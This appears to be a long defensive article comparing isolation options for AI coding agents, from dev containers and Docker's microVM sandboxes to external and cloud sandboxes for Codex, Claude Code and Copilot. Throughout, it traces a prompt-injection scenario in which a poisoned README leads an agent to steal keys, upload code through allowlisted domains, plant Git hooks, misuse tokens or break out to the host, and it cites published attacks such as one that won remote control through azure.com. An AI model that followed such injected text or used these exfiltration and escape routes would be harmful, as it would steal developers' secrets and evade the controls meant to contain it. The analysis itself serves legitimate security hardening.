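Anthropic's advice on what hostile code can steal is sounder than Trail of Bits'. When Anthropic introduced its sandbox runtime, it argued that a compromised agent can send out sensitive files if only the file system is isolated. Trail of Bits' container isolates only the file system by default, so a malicious repository can read and upload the Claude login stored there, and the GitHub login if the auditor has signed in. Trail of Bits also offers a setup in which several of a client's repositories share one container, so one hostile repository could copy the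 client's other code. An auditor can reduce these risks by giving each repository its own container, not signing in to GitHub there, and restricting network access from outside the container.

A dev container can still be unsafe when the developer trusts the repository, because the agent also reads issues, web pages and dependencies that other people wrote. Anthropic's advice to keep host secrets out of the container is therefore useful even for a project the developer wrote alone.

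### Two settings that undo the protection

Some projects need to start other containers, for example to run a test database. A common shortcut is to share the Docker socket, the file through which programs send commands to the Docker Engine, with the dev container. The injected script can then use the socket to start a second container with the host's files mounted in it, and read the cloud key from there. By sharing the socket, the developer gives the script the same power it would get from the 2025 Docker Desktop flaw.

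INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6406* (2026) adds that a container with full access to the socket may also obtain the user's logins for container registries, the services that store container images. Docker Desktop's optional Enhanced Container Isolation feature blocks containers from accessing the socket, but the same record describes a command-line option that bypassed it. Trail of Bits leaves the socket out by default. A developer whose agent needs Docker can instead give it a private Docker engine inside a virtual machine, as some microVM products do.

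A developer who runs Codex's built-in sandbox inside a container for extra protection may find that the sandbox doesn't start. It uses bubblewrap, which needs to create namespaces, and Docker's default restrictions can prevent that. OpenAI's secure dev container avoids this problem by loosening those restrictions. *Codex CLI in GitHub Codespaces* (Vaughan, 2026) reproduces its settings, which turn off Docker's seccomp filter and AppArmor profile and grant SYS_ADMIN, a broad capability that includes mounting file systems.

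Codex's commands then run inside a second sandbox that can again block the network and protect the .git folder. But the container is now a weaker barrier against programs that run outside that sandbox, such as an MCP server or a build the developer starts. The settings also remove Docker's protections against Copy Fail, so such a program can use the exploit until the kernel is patched.

Vaughan's *Running Codex CLI in Devcontainers and Docker Sandboxes* ranks three options from most to least secure: loosening the container's restrictions, using a weaker built-in sandbox that doesn't need namespaces, and relying on the container alone. This order is right about the inner sandbox but doesn't account for how loosening the container weakens the outer one. If the main concern is an attacker breaking out to the host, leaving Docker's restrictions in place is probably safer. Loosening them is easier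 to justify if the developer cares more about blocking uploads or protecting Git hooks.

Claude Code instead has a setting that weakens its inner Bash sandbox so that it can work inside an ordinary Docker container. Anthropic says this "considerably weakens security" and should be used only where something else enforces isolation. According to Anthropic, a missing dependency or an unsupported platform can also keep the sandbox from starting, and by default Claude Code then runs commands unsandboxed. A developer who relied on the sandbox can therefore lose it by moving to a container that lacks bubblewrap. Another setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start.

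### The five harms in a dev container

Suppose the poisoned README reaches an agent running in Anthropic's example container with permission prompts off. The script looks for the cloud key in the developer's home directory but doesn't find it, because Docker hasn't shared that directory with the container. This is the clearest improvement over Codex's built-in sandbox, which leaves the key readable. The script can still read the Claude login, any keys in the project folder and any keys the developer passed into the container.

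The script can send data out of a dev container more easily than under Codex's defaults, which give commands no network access. Anthropic's firewall blocks a plain upload to a website outside its allowlist, but not a connection over SSH or through an allowed service. A container without a firewall, such as Trail of Bits' in its default configuration, doesn't block the upload at all. A developer who switches from Codex's sandbox to such a container gains protection for the files on the laptop but makes the project's source code easier to steal.

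A dev container protects against code planted in the project better than the built-in sandbox does. The altered copy of Prettier from OpenAI's example would normally run inside the container with the developer's other tools, away from the cloud key. But the project folder is still on the host, so running the build or opening the project outside the container would start the planted code there. Git hooks are more exposed than under Codex, because the script can write to .git in a dev container. A hook runs in the container if the developer commits from the container's terminal, but on the host if they use a separate Git application.

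A dev container doesn't prevent misuse of granted access and can make it more likely. Under Codex's defaults, a script that finds a GitHub token can't push because it has no network access. In Trail of Bits' container, the script has network access and possibly a saved GitHub login. Developers also often choose a container so that they can turn off permission prompts, and then nobody sees the push before it happens.

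A container helps against breakouts mainly when they exploit flaws in the agent program, such as Heapjack and Overpatch. On Linux, the script can still reach the host's kernel, much as it can from the built-in sandbox.

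## MicroVMs on the developer's own machine

When the agent runs in a microVM, a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail no longer gives the agent direct access to the host. Docker Sandboxes is Docker's microVM product for laptops. A developer runs a command such as "sbx run claude" in a project folder, which starts a microVM containing Claude Code and shares the folder with it. According to Docker's *Codex*, Codex runs there without approval prompts by default, so almost all of the protection has to come from the microVM and the programs around it.

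### From containers to microVMs

Docker's first preview, released in November 2025, ran each agent in a container inside Docker Desktop's virtual machine. Docker announced at the same time that it would switch to microVMs. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) also argued against sandboxes built on the host's operating system. It said they cover only the agent's process, so the agent keeps needing access to the host to install packages or run code, and each request interrupts the developer. Codex's sandbox lets an agent run tests without asking, but the complaint is fair about installing packages, which needs network access.

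The microVM version followed on 30 January 2026, for macOS and Windows. Docker (2026) said it also chose microVMs because containers work well only until the agent needs to run Docker itself, and because full virtual machines are slow, manual and hard to reuse across projects. In TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*, Docker's president, Mark Cavage, added that containers are built on the assumption that nobody changes an image once it is running, whereas an agent starts by installing packages, modifying files and launching databases.

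The need to run Docker is the strongest of these reasons. An agent whose tests start a database in a container needs a Docker Engine, and sharing the host's engine is unsafe. Being able to change a running environment doesn't require a microVM, since developers change running containers all the time and dev containers depend on this.

On a Mac, Docker Desktop already ran the preview's containers inside a shared virtual machine, so the switch to microVMs did more to separate agents from each other than from the host. Docker has since added Linux support, and the gain is larger there because ordinary containers share the host's kernel.

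### What the separate kernel changes

Docker's *Isolation layers* lists five layers of protection: the hypervisor, the network, the Docker Engine, the workspace and the credential proxy. The hypervisor layer gives each sandbox its own kernel. The agent runs as an ordinary user but can become root with sudo. Docker says it relies on the hypervisor to contain the agent, not on user permissions inside the virtual machine.

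If the script from the poisoned README exploits Copy Fail in such a sandbox, it gains root on the guest, which it could already get with sudo. To reach the host's files, it would have to exploit a second flaw, in the software that separates the guest from the host. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, which describes a trial by the university's software operations staff, gives this as the main reason for choosing a microVM over a container.

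Each sandbox also has its own Docker Engine, so an agent can build images and start containers without touching the host's engine. This weakens the runc attacks that begin with a malicious Dockerfile, because an attacker who escapes the container when the agent builds that Dockerfile is still inside the microVM. The developer remains at risk if they later build the same Dockerfile on the host. Warski, a developer who compared Docker Sandboxes with the container-based tool Sandcat, found that only Docker's product let an agent run tests that start containers. Sandcat can't safely allow a nested engine because the engine would need permission to change the container's network rules.

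The separate kernel doesn't protect the host-side programs that handle requests from the sandbox, such as the virtual machine monitor, the file-sharing system and the network proxy. A flaw in one of them could let an attacker escape the sandbox without attacking the hypervisor, as the 2025 flaw in Docker Desktop did.

Docker also documents some intended connections between the sandbox and the host that an attacker could misuse. A process in the sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard but can't read text already there. An injected script could replace a command the developer had just copied, and the developer might then paste the attacker's version into a terminal on the host. Docker advises checking the clipboard after running untrusted code.

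A sandbox keeps its contents until the developer deletes it. Stopping and restarting it preserves installed packages, containers and the agent's history, along with any malicious program a script installed. Developers who want a clean environment for each task have to delete the old sandbox and create another.

On Linux, developers can get a similar kernel boundary without Docker's product. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* shows how to make Podman, an alternative to Docker, start each container as a microVM. The commands are nearly the same as for ordinary containers, but the default memory allowance is too small for many tasks, and the microVM starts as root even if the Dockerfile names another user.

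### Which addresses the sandbox can contact

All TCP traffic, including web requests and SSH, leaves the sandbox through a proxy on the host. Because the proxy enforces the network rules from outside the microVM, an agent with root access inside can't delete them. In Trail of Bits' container, by contrast, a hostile script could use sudo to remove the firewall.

Docker's *Local policy* describes three sets of network rules, and the developer chooses one before the first sandbox starts. Open allows all outbound traffic. Balanced blocks everything except common development services, such as package registries, code hosts and model providers. Locked Down blocks everything, including the model provider, until the developer allows the addresses the agent needs.

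Docker's rules have become stricter since the launch. According to Docker's *Network policies*, new sandboxes in March 2026 could still reach the whole internet except private networks, so the script could have uploaded the project to any public server. The current product also addresses two gaps in Anthropic's dev container firewall. It blocks SSH unless a rule allows the destination, and its own DNS resolver enforces the network policy, which makes it harder to leak data through domain lookups.

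Balanced still leaves several ways to send data out. Its list includes every address under blob.core.windows.net, where Microsoft's customers store files. An attacker can rent storage there and get an address that the rule allows. Docker warns that another entry, for every address under googleapis.com, covers many services besides Google's AI models, and recommends removing entries the project doesn't need.

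Removing the broad entries still leaves some risk, because even a single allowed site may let strangers store data. Docker warns that an agent could send data out through GitHub's user-generated content. It also mentions domain fronting, in which a request goes to an allowed domain but the hosting network behind that domain passes it to a different site.

The University of Cambridge's team recommends starting with Balanced and listing each project's extra domains in a file beside the code, where colleagues can see new domains in merge requests. But the agent can edit this file too and might add an attacker's domain, so developers should check it before using it to create another sandbox.

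### How the credential proxy works

Each request Claude Code sends to its model at Anthropic includes a key that identifies the paying customer. Unlike Anthropic's dev container, Docker Sandboxes keeps the key on the host, in the operating system's keychain if there is one.

Docker's *Architecture* traces such a request. The agent creates it with a placeholder instead of the key, and the microVM sends it to the proxy on the host. The proxy checks whether the network policy allows the destination. If it does, the proxy fetches the real key, replaces the placeholder in the request's header with it and sends the request to Anthropic. The reply comes back through the proxy, and the key never enters the sandbox.

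The proxy must decrypt web traffic to do this. Docker explains that the sandbox trusts a certificate authority belonging to the proxy, so the proxy can read a request, apply the rules and encrypt the request again for the real server. Some programs accept only the server's original certificate. According to Docker's earlier documentation, a developer could let these programs' traffic bypass decryption, but the proxy then couldn't add keys or detect domain fronting.

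For keys that the developer sets up for other services, the proxy replaces the placeholder only in headers and only for the domains the developer has named. If it also replaced the placeholder in request bodies, a script could post the placeholder as a comment on an allowed website and read back the real key.

A stolen placeholder is useless outside the sandbox, but a script inside can still use the real key through the proxy. This access matters most for GitHub. Docker's *Manage credentials* shows how to give the proxy the token from GitHub's command-line tool so that the agent can open pull requests. That token usually works for every repository the developer can write to. The proxy adds it to any request to GitHub's domains, whether the developer's task or the poisoned README prompted the request.

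Docker also makes stored service keys available to every sandbox by default. If a developer stores a GitHub token for work on an employer's project and later opens a stranger's repository in another sandbox, code in that repository can use the token too. The option to limit a key to one named sandbox is well worth using, and a token that works for only one repository would limit the damage further.

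SSH keys have a similar weakness. By default, Docker forwards the host's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs data with them, into sandboxes. Processes inside can't copy the keys but can request signatures. An injected script could therefore sign a malicious commit as the developer, even if the network rules block SSH connections. Developers who don't need forwarding can turn it off.

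An earlier version of the product wrote container registry logins into a file inside the microVM, where the agent could read them, according to the blog Arrange Act Assert. According to Docker's current documentation, these logins stay on the host. The documentation also describes a setting, OAuth passthrough, that sends a real login token into the sandbox.

### Planted code in the shared workspace

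By default, the sandbox can read and change the developer's real project folder, so the microVM does nothing to keep planted code off the host. Docker recommends treating files changed in a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor, and it lists several kinds that can run automatically:

| File the agent can change | When the planted code runs |
| :- | :- |
| Git hooks | When the developer commits, pushes or uses certain other Git commands |
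| Build files, such as a Makefile or package.json | When the developer builds the project or installs its dependencies |
| Editor settings | When the developer opens the project |
| Settings for coding agents, such as .claude/settings.json | When an agent that reads those settings starts |
| Instructions for a build server | When someone pushes the change |

Most of these run on the host with the developer's full permissions. Instructions for a build server run elsewhere, but that server may hold keys for publishing the software. Git hooks are particularly easy to miss because they don't appear in Git's list of changes.

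Docker's clone mode prevents most of this. It shares the repository as read-only and gives the agent a private copy inside the microVM. The developer then fetches the agent's commits through Git, which doesn't transfer hooks. Nothing changes in the developer's own files until they merge the result.

Clone mode also keeps the altered copy of Prettier in OpenAI's example inside the microVM if the project has Git ignore the node_modules folder, because the agent then never commits the copy. A malicious line in a build script can still reach the host if the developer merges it without noticing, but it does appear among the changes under review.

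The protection applies only to writing, so the agent can still read everything in the repository folder, including files that Git ignores, such as a .env file with the project's passwords and keys. Docker suggests storing those secrets elsewhere or supplying them through the credential proxy.

Sharing the folder can also expose files outside it. A hard link gives a file a second name, which can be in a different folder. If the shared folder contains a hard link to a file elsewhere on the disk, the agent can read and change that file through the link. The sandbox doesn't follow symbolic links out of the shared folder, but it checks only the path the agent uses, so it doesn't detect hard links.

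A developer can have the proxy obtain a key by running a command on the host, such as a small helper program. If that command ran in the project folder, an agent could replace the helper with a malicious program, which would then run on the host. To prevent this, Docker runs the command in a new temporary folder and tells users to keep helpers out of any folder the agent can write to.

A separate folder holds skills, which are instructions and scripts that agents can load for particular tasks. Several sandboxes can share this folder, and a sandbox with write access can change what an agent in another sandbox loads. Docker describes the folder as read-only by default in one passage and as writable in another, so it is safer for users who work with untrusted projects to set the mode themselves or turn sharing off.

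### What outsiders have tested

Much of the evidence for these protections comes from Docker's own documentation, but outsiders have confirmed some of it by examining the product. Rivet's *We Reverse-Engineered Docker Sandbox's Undocumented MicroVM API* found a separate Docker Engine for each microVM and a proxy that decrypts web traffic. Rivet wanted to build its own tool on top of the product and did not try to break out of the sandbox. A developer writing for DZone found no API keys in the sandbox's environment, although the agent could still make authenticated requests. That supports Docker's account of the credential proxy in ordinary use, but doesn't prove that a hostile program could never obtain a key.

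INNOQ (2026), a review by a software consultancy, concludes that Docker Sandboxes makes working without permission prompts largely safe, with far less effort than containers or an agent's own sandbox. It also warns that the product is young and still changing, and that Docker had not settled the licence. The University of Cambridge likewise calls its recommendation provisional. Both sources are useful evidence that developers can work with the product, but neither describes an attempt to attack it.

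TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested four sandboxes against six kinds of attack, using a fake app with a .env file full of API keys. None of the sandboxes blocked every attack, though all were better than no sandbox. One of the four was a "Docker sandbox", but TNG had built it from ordinary containers, so the results don't apply to Docker's microVM product.

Nono, another of TNG's four, limits agents through the host's kernel and has no virtual machine. Amiet's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares it with Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell for Kudelski Security. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) explains that nono can give each tool the agent calls its own narrow permissions. This addresses a weakness of microVMs, in which an agent can use every key it was given throughout the session. Nono offers less protection than a microVM against an attacker with a kernel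 exploit, because it relies on the host's kernel to enforce its limits.

### Keeping the agent outside the sandbox

Docker puts the whole agent in the microVM. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a design that instead leaves the agent on the host and sends only its commands to a virtual machine. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, worked on the design with the AI lab Prime Radiant and published three prototypes in November 2026.

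Each prototype is a small server on the developer's computer. When the model issues a command, the agent sends it to the server at a local address. The server runs it in a Linux system that can access only the folders the developer has shared, and the agent passes the output back to the model. All three servers use the same protocol, so a developer can change the sandbox without changing the agent.

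The prototypes isolate commands in different ways:

- The first uses v86, an emulator that imitates a PC entirely in software and runs inside Node.js. It needs no virtualization features from the host. The emulated PC is a 32-bit machine, so programs made only for 64-bit systems won't run.
- The second uses Apple's container software, which gives each Linux container its own lightweight virtual machine on a Mac.
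- The third uses Microsoft's Quicksand with QEMU, a long-established program for running virtual machines.

The sandbox has no network access by default. A developer who needs it can start a proxy that allows chosen web addresses and adds keys to requests, much as Docker's proxy does. A web page shows recent requests and lets the developer change the rules while the agent works.

An external sandbox can stay completely offline because the agent contacts its model from the host. When the agent runs inside the microVM, the network rules must allow at least the model provider's address, which attackers may also be able to use. Willison (2026) mentions on his blog a way to send stolen data out through the file-upload service in Anthropic's API.

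Willison argues for keeping the agent outside the sandbox because an agent inside it can change itself and its immediate environment, which leads to strange behaviour. Keeping it outside also makes the boundary clearer and easier to check. This separation also helps against a hostile script. If the script and Claude Code run in the same microVM, the script can alter Claude Code's settings or add a hook that runs in every later session. If the script runs in a sandbox separate from the agent, it can't reach the agent's program or its settings in the home directory.

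He also wants protection that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, particularly for people using cheaper models that are easier to fool. Willison's blog describes an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that supports this. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tricked Claude into unpacking an archive and running a Python program that loaded a malicious file from the archive. Rehberger claims the attack works 80 per cent of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. An offline virtual machine would have kept the process from contacting the attacker, though it would not have prevented Claude's mistake.

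### Tools that remain on the host

Willison promises that every command runs in the sandbox. But a coding agent can read files and fetch web pages without running a command, so the design's safety also depends on how it handles those tools.

His simplest example uses Pi, which has no built-in sandbox. The command that starts Pi turns off all its built-in tools, and an extension provides replacements that work through the sandbox. Turning off the built-in tools is essential because the model could otherwise follow an instruction in the README to read the cloud key with one of them, and the virtual machine would not prevent this.

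Claude Code has the same weakness if the developer redirects only its shell commands. As with its Bash sandbox, the file and web tools stay outside and could still read and send the key. To prevent this, the developer has to replace the file tools and turn off or restrict the web tool. Codex's default web search is less exposed because it doesn't fetch live pages.

Local MCP servers run on the host in both designs. With an external sandbox, the servers the developer has installed keep their usual permissions. In Docker's product, the agent runs inside the microVM but connects to a gateway on the host, which can start local MCP servers there. If one of those servers starts a container, it uses the host's Docker Engine. Docker tells users to treat local MCP servers as trusted parts of the host. In either design, a local MCP server that can read any file on the host therefore exposes the cloud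 key.

Docker's arrangement is the safer default for Claude Code and Codex because it confines tools that the developer has forgotten about. An external sandbox suits an agent like Pi better because one option removes all of its built-in tools.

### The five harms with the agent inside or outside

In both designs, the script from the README can't find the cloud key because the home directory isn't shared with the virtual machine. Both the script and the model can still read a .env file in the project. The agent's own login is safe from the script in an external sandbox, and in Docker's product when the proxy manages the login, but not in a microVM without a credential proxy, such as a basic Podman setup where Claude Code is logged in inside the virtual machine.

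Sending data out is hardest from an external sandbox with the network closed. In Docker Sandboxes with the Balanced rules, the script can upload the source code to storage the attacker rented from Microsoft. If the developer has stored a GitHub token, the script may also be able to publish the code from the developer's account.

Planted code is more dangerous with an external sandbox than with Docker's clone mode. Willison's example shares the project folder with write access, so the altered copy of Prettier is on the host as soon as the script saves it. The script can also add a hook to the project's .claude folder. Claude Code runs on the host, so it could run that hook there the next time it starts. If the agent ran inside Docker's microVM, the hook would run there too, unless the developer also used Claude Code outside it. Developers who use an external sandbox should therefore make the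 project's agent settings read-only for the virtual machine.

Neither design can detect an unwanted push to the team's repository. But an external sandbox starts with no network access and no keys, so the script can push only if the developer has added both.

The designs also differ in which flaws would let an attacker reach the host. A microVM around the whole agent contains the damage from bugs such as Heapjack and Overpatch, much as a container does, but if the agent runs outside the microVM, the same kind of bug can give the attacker control of the host. Both designs are much stronger than a container on Linux against a script that attacks the kernel.

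## Disposable cloud sandboxes

A developer can also run the agent on a machine in a provider's data centre and delete the machine when the task ends. The script from the poisoned README then can't search the laptop's home directory, write to its clipboard or attack a local MCP server, because it runs on a different computer. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Matin (2025) calls giving the agent its own computer the first practical safeguard.

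In exchange, the developer has to trust the provider with the source code. The provider's servers usually run other customers' agents too, so an agent that escapes its sandbox threatens those customers and the provider more than the developer's laptop.

### Firecracker and shared servers

Amazon built Firecracker to run small programs from many customers on the same servers. Containers would have left those customers sharing a kernel. Conventional virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory to give each program its own.

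Firecracker gives each workload its own guest kernel but leaves out most of the hardware that a conventional virtual machine emulates. The guest gets little more than a disk, a network card and a text console. Emulating fewer devices leaves an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw.

Amazon also planned for an attacker who finds a flaw in Firecracker. A companion program called the jailer starts each Firecracker process with few permissions and access to very little of the server's disk. A script that escaped the guest by taking over this process would still be inside something like a container, and would need to exploit another flaw to reach other customers.

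According to Amazon, a Firecracker microVM with a minimal Linux guest starts its first program within about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes to the memory the guest uses.

Coding agents have similar needs to Amazon's original customers. A provider can't tell which of its customers' agents has just read a README containing malicious instructions, so it has to isolate all of them as if they were hostile. The work also comes in bursts, and a team might start twenty tasks at once and then none for an hour. If machines are quick and cheap to start, each task can have a new one. Reusing a machine would expose each task to whatever the previous one left behind.

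### Renting a machine

Fly.io, a hosting company, sells Firecracker machines called Sprites for coding agents, with Claude preinstalled. Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers* reports that a Sprite comes online in one to twelve seconds. Amazon's startup figure is much lower, but it covers only a bare guest, without the storage and tools an agent needs.

E2B, a service made for AI agents, also uses Firecracker. According to Docker, a competitor, customers can host E2B's software in their own Amazon or Google cloud account. That would suit a company that doesn't want to keep its source code with another provider.

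Docker's cloud sandboxes use the same microVM design as its laptop product, with a virtual machine monitor that Docker wrote. One command recreates a sandbox's files in the cloud or back on the laptop, so a developer can close the laptop while the agent keeps working.

Cloudflare builds its Sandboxes on its container service. The word "container" alone doesn't show whether customers share a kernel, because a provider can run each container inside its own virtual machine.

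| Service | What the developer can return to | What the developer pays for |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sprites | The same disk, or an earlier checkpoint of it | Processor time, memory and storage |
| Docker's cloud version | A paused sandbox | Running time, by the second |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | A sandbox with the same name, which sleeps when idle | Processor time actually used |

All three services let a developer return to the same sandbox, so it is disposable only if the developer deletes it. Cloudflare's sandboxes were less persistent than the others when the service became generally available in 2026. Snapshots, which quickly restore an agent's files after a sandbox stops, were still a few weeks away.

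Docker's cloud sandboxes cost from $0.07 an hour (one processor and 2 GB of memory) to $1.12 an hour (sixteen processors and 32 GB). One with four processors and 8 GB costs $0.28 an hour, or about $45 a month if it runs eight hours a day for twenty days. Docker doesn't charge for paused sandboxes. The laptop version is free, and with either version the developer pays the model provider separately. For a professional developer running one agent, price probably isn't the main obstacle to using a cloud sandbox.

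Docker and Cloudflare both supply credentials through a proxy outside the sandbox. According to Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents*, the cloud proxy adds a custom key to every request to the site the developer has named, which the laptop product doesn't do. This helps an attacker slightly, because a hostile script doesn't have to find the placeholder first.

Developers can also undo the proxy's protection by signing in to an agent interactively, which may save login credentials in a file inside the sandbox. Docker warns that templates and the snapshots it uses to move sandboxes can include such files. The credentials would then remain in those copies even after the original sandbox was deleted.

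With Cloudflare's proxy, the developer writes the code that adds the credential and can customize it for each service. This could help against the misuse of granted access, since the code could add a token only to requests that read data. But someone has to write those rules for each service, and code that adds the token to every request is much shorter.

Companies that build their own agents can rent these machines through OpenAI's Agents SDK, a programming library. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) lists E2B and Cloudflare among seven services the SDK supports. The SDK keeps the harness separate from the machine that runs the commands, so credentials can stay where code written by the model can't read them. Willison's design for external sandboxes is similar but uses a local machine instead of a rented one.

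### Codex cloud's two phases

Some vendors supply the machine along with the agent. Codex comes with OpenAI's paid ChatGPT plans, so subscribers can use its cloud version without renting a machine. When OpenAI launched the cloud version in May 2025, each agent ran in its own container with no internet access, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). OpenAI added optional internet access the following month.

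OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how a task ran as of June 2026:

1. Codex creates a container and copies the chosen version of the repository into it.
2. A setup script installs the project's tools and dependencies. It has internet access and can read any secrets the developer has stored for it, such as a password for a private package registry.
3. Codex removes the secrets and applies the developer's network setting for the agent, which is off by default.
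4. The agent edits the code and runs commands until it has finished and checked its work.
5. Codex shows the developer its answer and a list of the changes. The developer can ask for more work or open a pull request.

Much of the protection comes from the order of these steps. By the time the agent reads the README in the fourth step, Codex has removed the registry password and cut off the network. Docker's laptop product, by contrast, leaves the network and the developer's keys available throughout the session.

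Under these defaults, the stranger's script finds none of the developer's personal files and no stored secrets. It can read the source code but can't upload it, push to the repository or publish a package. If it breaks out of the container, it reaches OpenAI's infrastructure, not the developer's laptop. That would still be serious for OpenAI and perhaps for other customers. OpenAI describes the environments as containers that it manages, and the developer has to rely on OpenAI to keep them apart.

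The script can still plant code in the project, because Codex includes the script's edits to tracked files in the changes it shows the developer at the end. OpenAI recommends always reviewing the agent's output and work log.

The two phases don't protect against hostile code that runs during setup. Package managers can run code supplied by the packages they install, so a malicious dependency could read the registry password and upload it before the agent starts, without the attacker having to fool a model.

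An injected agent could also prepare such a theft for later. While offline, it could add a malicious package to the project's dependencies. If the developer merged the change, the next setup would download the package and run it with the network on and the secrets present. New dependencies therefore deserve closer review than ordinary edits.

The setup script can also leave secrets behind, since many tools save logins to a configuration file. Codex removes the secrets it supplied, but any copy the script wrote to disk would presumably remain for the agent to read. OpenAI suggests using a shell startup file for settings that need to last into the agent phase, and a developer who put a password there would leave it available to the agent.

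Some projects need secrets while the agent works. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer explains that his Python program calls several language models, so Codex needs the API keys for as long as the container runs, and secrets that disappear after setup don't help him. He could store the keys as ordinary environment variables, which last for the whole task, but the program would also need internet access to use them. His agent would then have the keys and a way to send them out, as it might on a laptop.

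### What returns when the network is on

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a developer asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue. The issue includes a claim that a short command is failing and a request for its output. Codex runs the command, which sends the project's latest commit to an outside server. This leak doesn't require breaking out of the container. Willison nevertheless called OpenAI's approach sensible when the feature appeared, because internet access is off by default and users who turn it on can choose an allowlist.

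OpenAI offers three starting points for the allowlist: an empty list, a preset of common sites for downloading dependencies, and no restriction. A developer can add domains to either of the first two.

The preset was unsafe in at least one respect from early on. In Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, a security researcher noticed that its 71 domains included azure.com. Anyone can rent a server from Microsoft and give it an address ending in azure.com. The researcher did so and put instructions in a GitHub issue. Codex then downloaded and ran a program that gave him remote control of its machine, where he could read the source code and the environment variables.

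He reported this to OpenAI on 10 June 2025, and OpenAI closed the report the same day as not applicable. Azure.com was still on the list in May 2026. OpenAI warns users about the risks of turning on network access, but a developer who picks a list called "Common dependencies" could reasonably expect it to exclude servers that anyone can rent.

Removing azure.com wouldn't make the rest of the list safe. In *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, PromptArmor rates the preset as high risk and a custom list as medium. It warns that, even with a custom list, injected instructions can include the attacker's own key for an allowed service, so that the agent uploads the developer's files to the attacker's account. An attacker can use even the npm registry this way, because anyone with a free account can publish a package there (PromptArmor, *What domains should I add to my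 allowlist*).

A separate setting allows only web requests meant for fetching information. It would block the upload in OpenAI's example and stop an agent from publishing an npm package, while leaving most downloads working. It is well worth turning on, but an agent can still leak a key by including it in the address of a page it requests from an attacker's server. Combining the setting with an allowlist of only the few domains the project needs leaves an attacker far fewer ways to get data out.

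In December 2026, OpenAI gave Codex cloud a browser and a desktop so that it could test apps as a person would. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* reports that developers can now also supply credentials that expire automatically, and can let Codex reach private databases through Tailscale, a service that connects machines over a private network. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful. But an agent that can query a company's database puts far more data at risk of theft than one with only a repository, and it isn't clear how this access fits with the offline agent phase. Developers who use these features should check what the agent can reach while it works, and not assume the original two phases still protect them.

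### Claude Code on the web and Copilot

According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, Claude Code on the web runs each session in a new Ubuntu virtual machine. Unlike Codex's default network setting, its default lets Claude reach a long list of package registries, cloud services and other sites throughout the session, so it can install a missing dependency without help.

The script from the README can also reach the addresses on the list, which include every address under amazonaws.com, where an attacker can rent storage. By default, Claude Code on the web therefore protects source code against theft less well than Codex cloud does.

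Anthropic offers stricter network settings, including a custom list and one called None. Even with None, Claude Code can contact Anthropic's API. Connectors, which link Claude to services such as an issue tracker, also still work because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. A developer who chooses None to protect a sensitive project should remove any connectors the project doesn't need.

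Claude Code on the web has stronger protections for GitHub. A proxy keeps the developer's real GitHub token outside the virtual machine and gives a more limited credential to the Git program inside it. The proxy allows pushes only to the branch the session is working on, and limits GitHub API requests to repositories attached to the session. An agent hijacked by prompt injection therefore can't push straight to the main branch or alter the developer's other projects. These limits make the proxy more useful than one that only hides the token.

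The agent can still open pull requests and post comments. If the repository is public, a comment could expose a key or private notes. A developer can also bypass the proxy's protection by supplying a GitHub token as an environment variable, which goes into the machine unchanged.

Anthropic has no separate store for other secrets. Any command Claude runs can read the environment variables, as can anyone else who uses the same environment, so Anthropic tells users not to put keys there. Codex's setup-only secrets are better for a project that needs a password only to install its dependencies. Neither default works well for tests that need a secret while they run. OpenAI recommends a credential proxy for such secrets in the environments developers connect to its agent service, because code the agent writes can read anything in the environment.

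GitHub limits its Copilot coding agent's network access with a firewall that is on by default. It allows the hosts Copilot needs to work with GitHub, along with a recommended list of sites for dependencies. When the firewall blocks a request while Copilot is preparing a pull request, Copilot's service adds a warning to the pull request's description, so the reviewer learns that something in the session tried to contact an unexpected address. A script that uploads data through an allowed site would not trigger the warning.

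### What deleting the machine removes

If the script alters the project's copy of Prettier in Codex cloud, the developer's editor never runs the altered copy, because it is in a container the developer never opens. Git usually leaves that copy out of the proposed change, so it disappears with the container. The same is true of a Git hook, a shell startup file or a malicious program left running in the background.

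However, vendors keep part of the environment to save time. Codex stores the container's state after setup for up to twelve hours, and Anthropic stores the disk after its setup script runs for about seven days. Both vendors make the copy before the agent starts work, so it shouldn't include anything a prompt-injected agent planted.

The stored copy could include a malicious package installed during setup. Every new task would then start with that package until the copy expired or someone changed the setup. On Codex's Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment shares the stored copy, so one bad installation could affect a whole team. A team that discovers a malicious dependency should reset the stored copy as well as remove the package from the project.

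Deleting the machine also doesn't remove malicious changes from the code the developer gets back. If the script put a backdoor in the login page, the backdoor comes back with the other changes and enters the codebase when someone merges them. Altered build scripts and agent settings can come back the same way. As with Docker's clone mode, though, the developer can review the changes before running any of them on the laptop.

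### The argument for keeping the machine

Kurt Mackey, Fly.io's chief executive, thinks disposable sandboxes are wrong for agents such as Claude. When a reviewer asks for changes to a pull request, an agent on a persistent machine can resume where it stopped without rebuilding its environment. He also compares Claude to a "hyperproductive five-year-old savant" that wants to put its finger in every socket, and argues that such an agent should have its own computer to experiment on. If the agent damages the computer, the developer can return to a checkpoint.

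A developer can keep a container for months or delete a microVM after one command, although Techzine treats Mackey's "ephemeral sandboxes" as another name for containers. Fly.io needs separate arguments for Firecracker and for persistence, because the benefits of a separate kernel aren't a reason to keep the machine.

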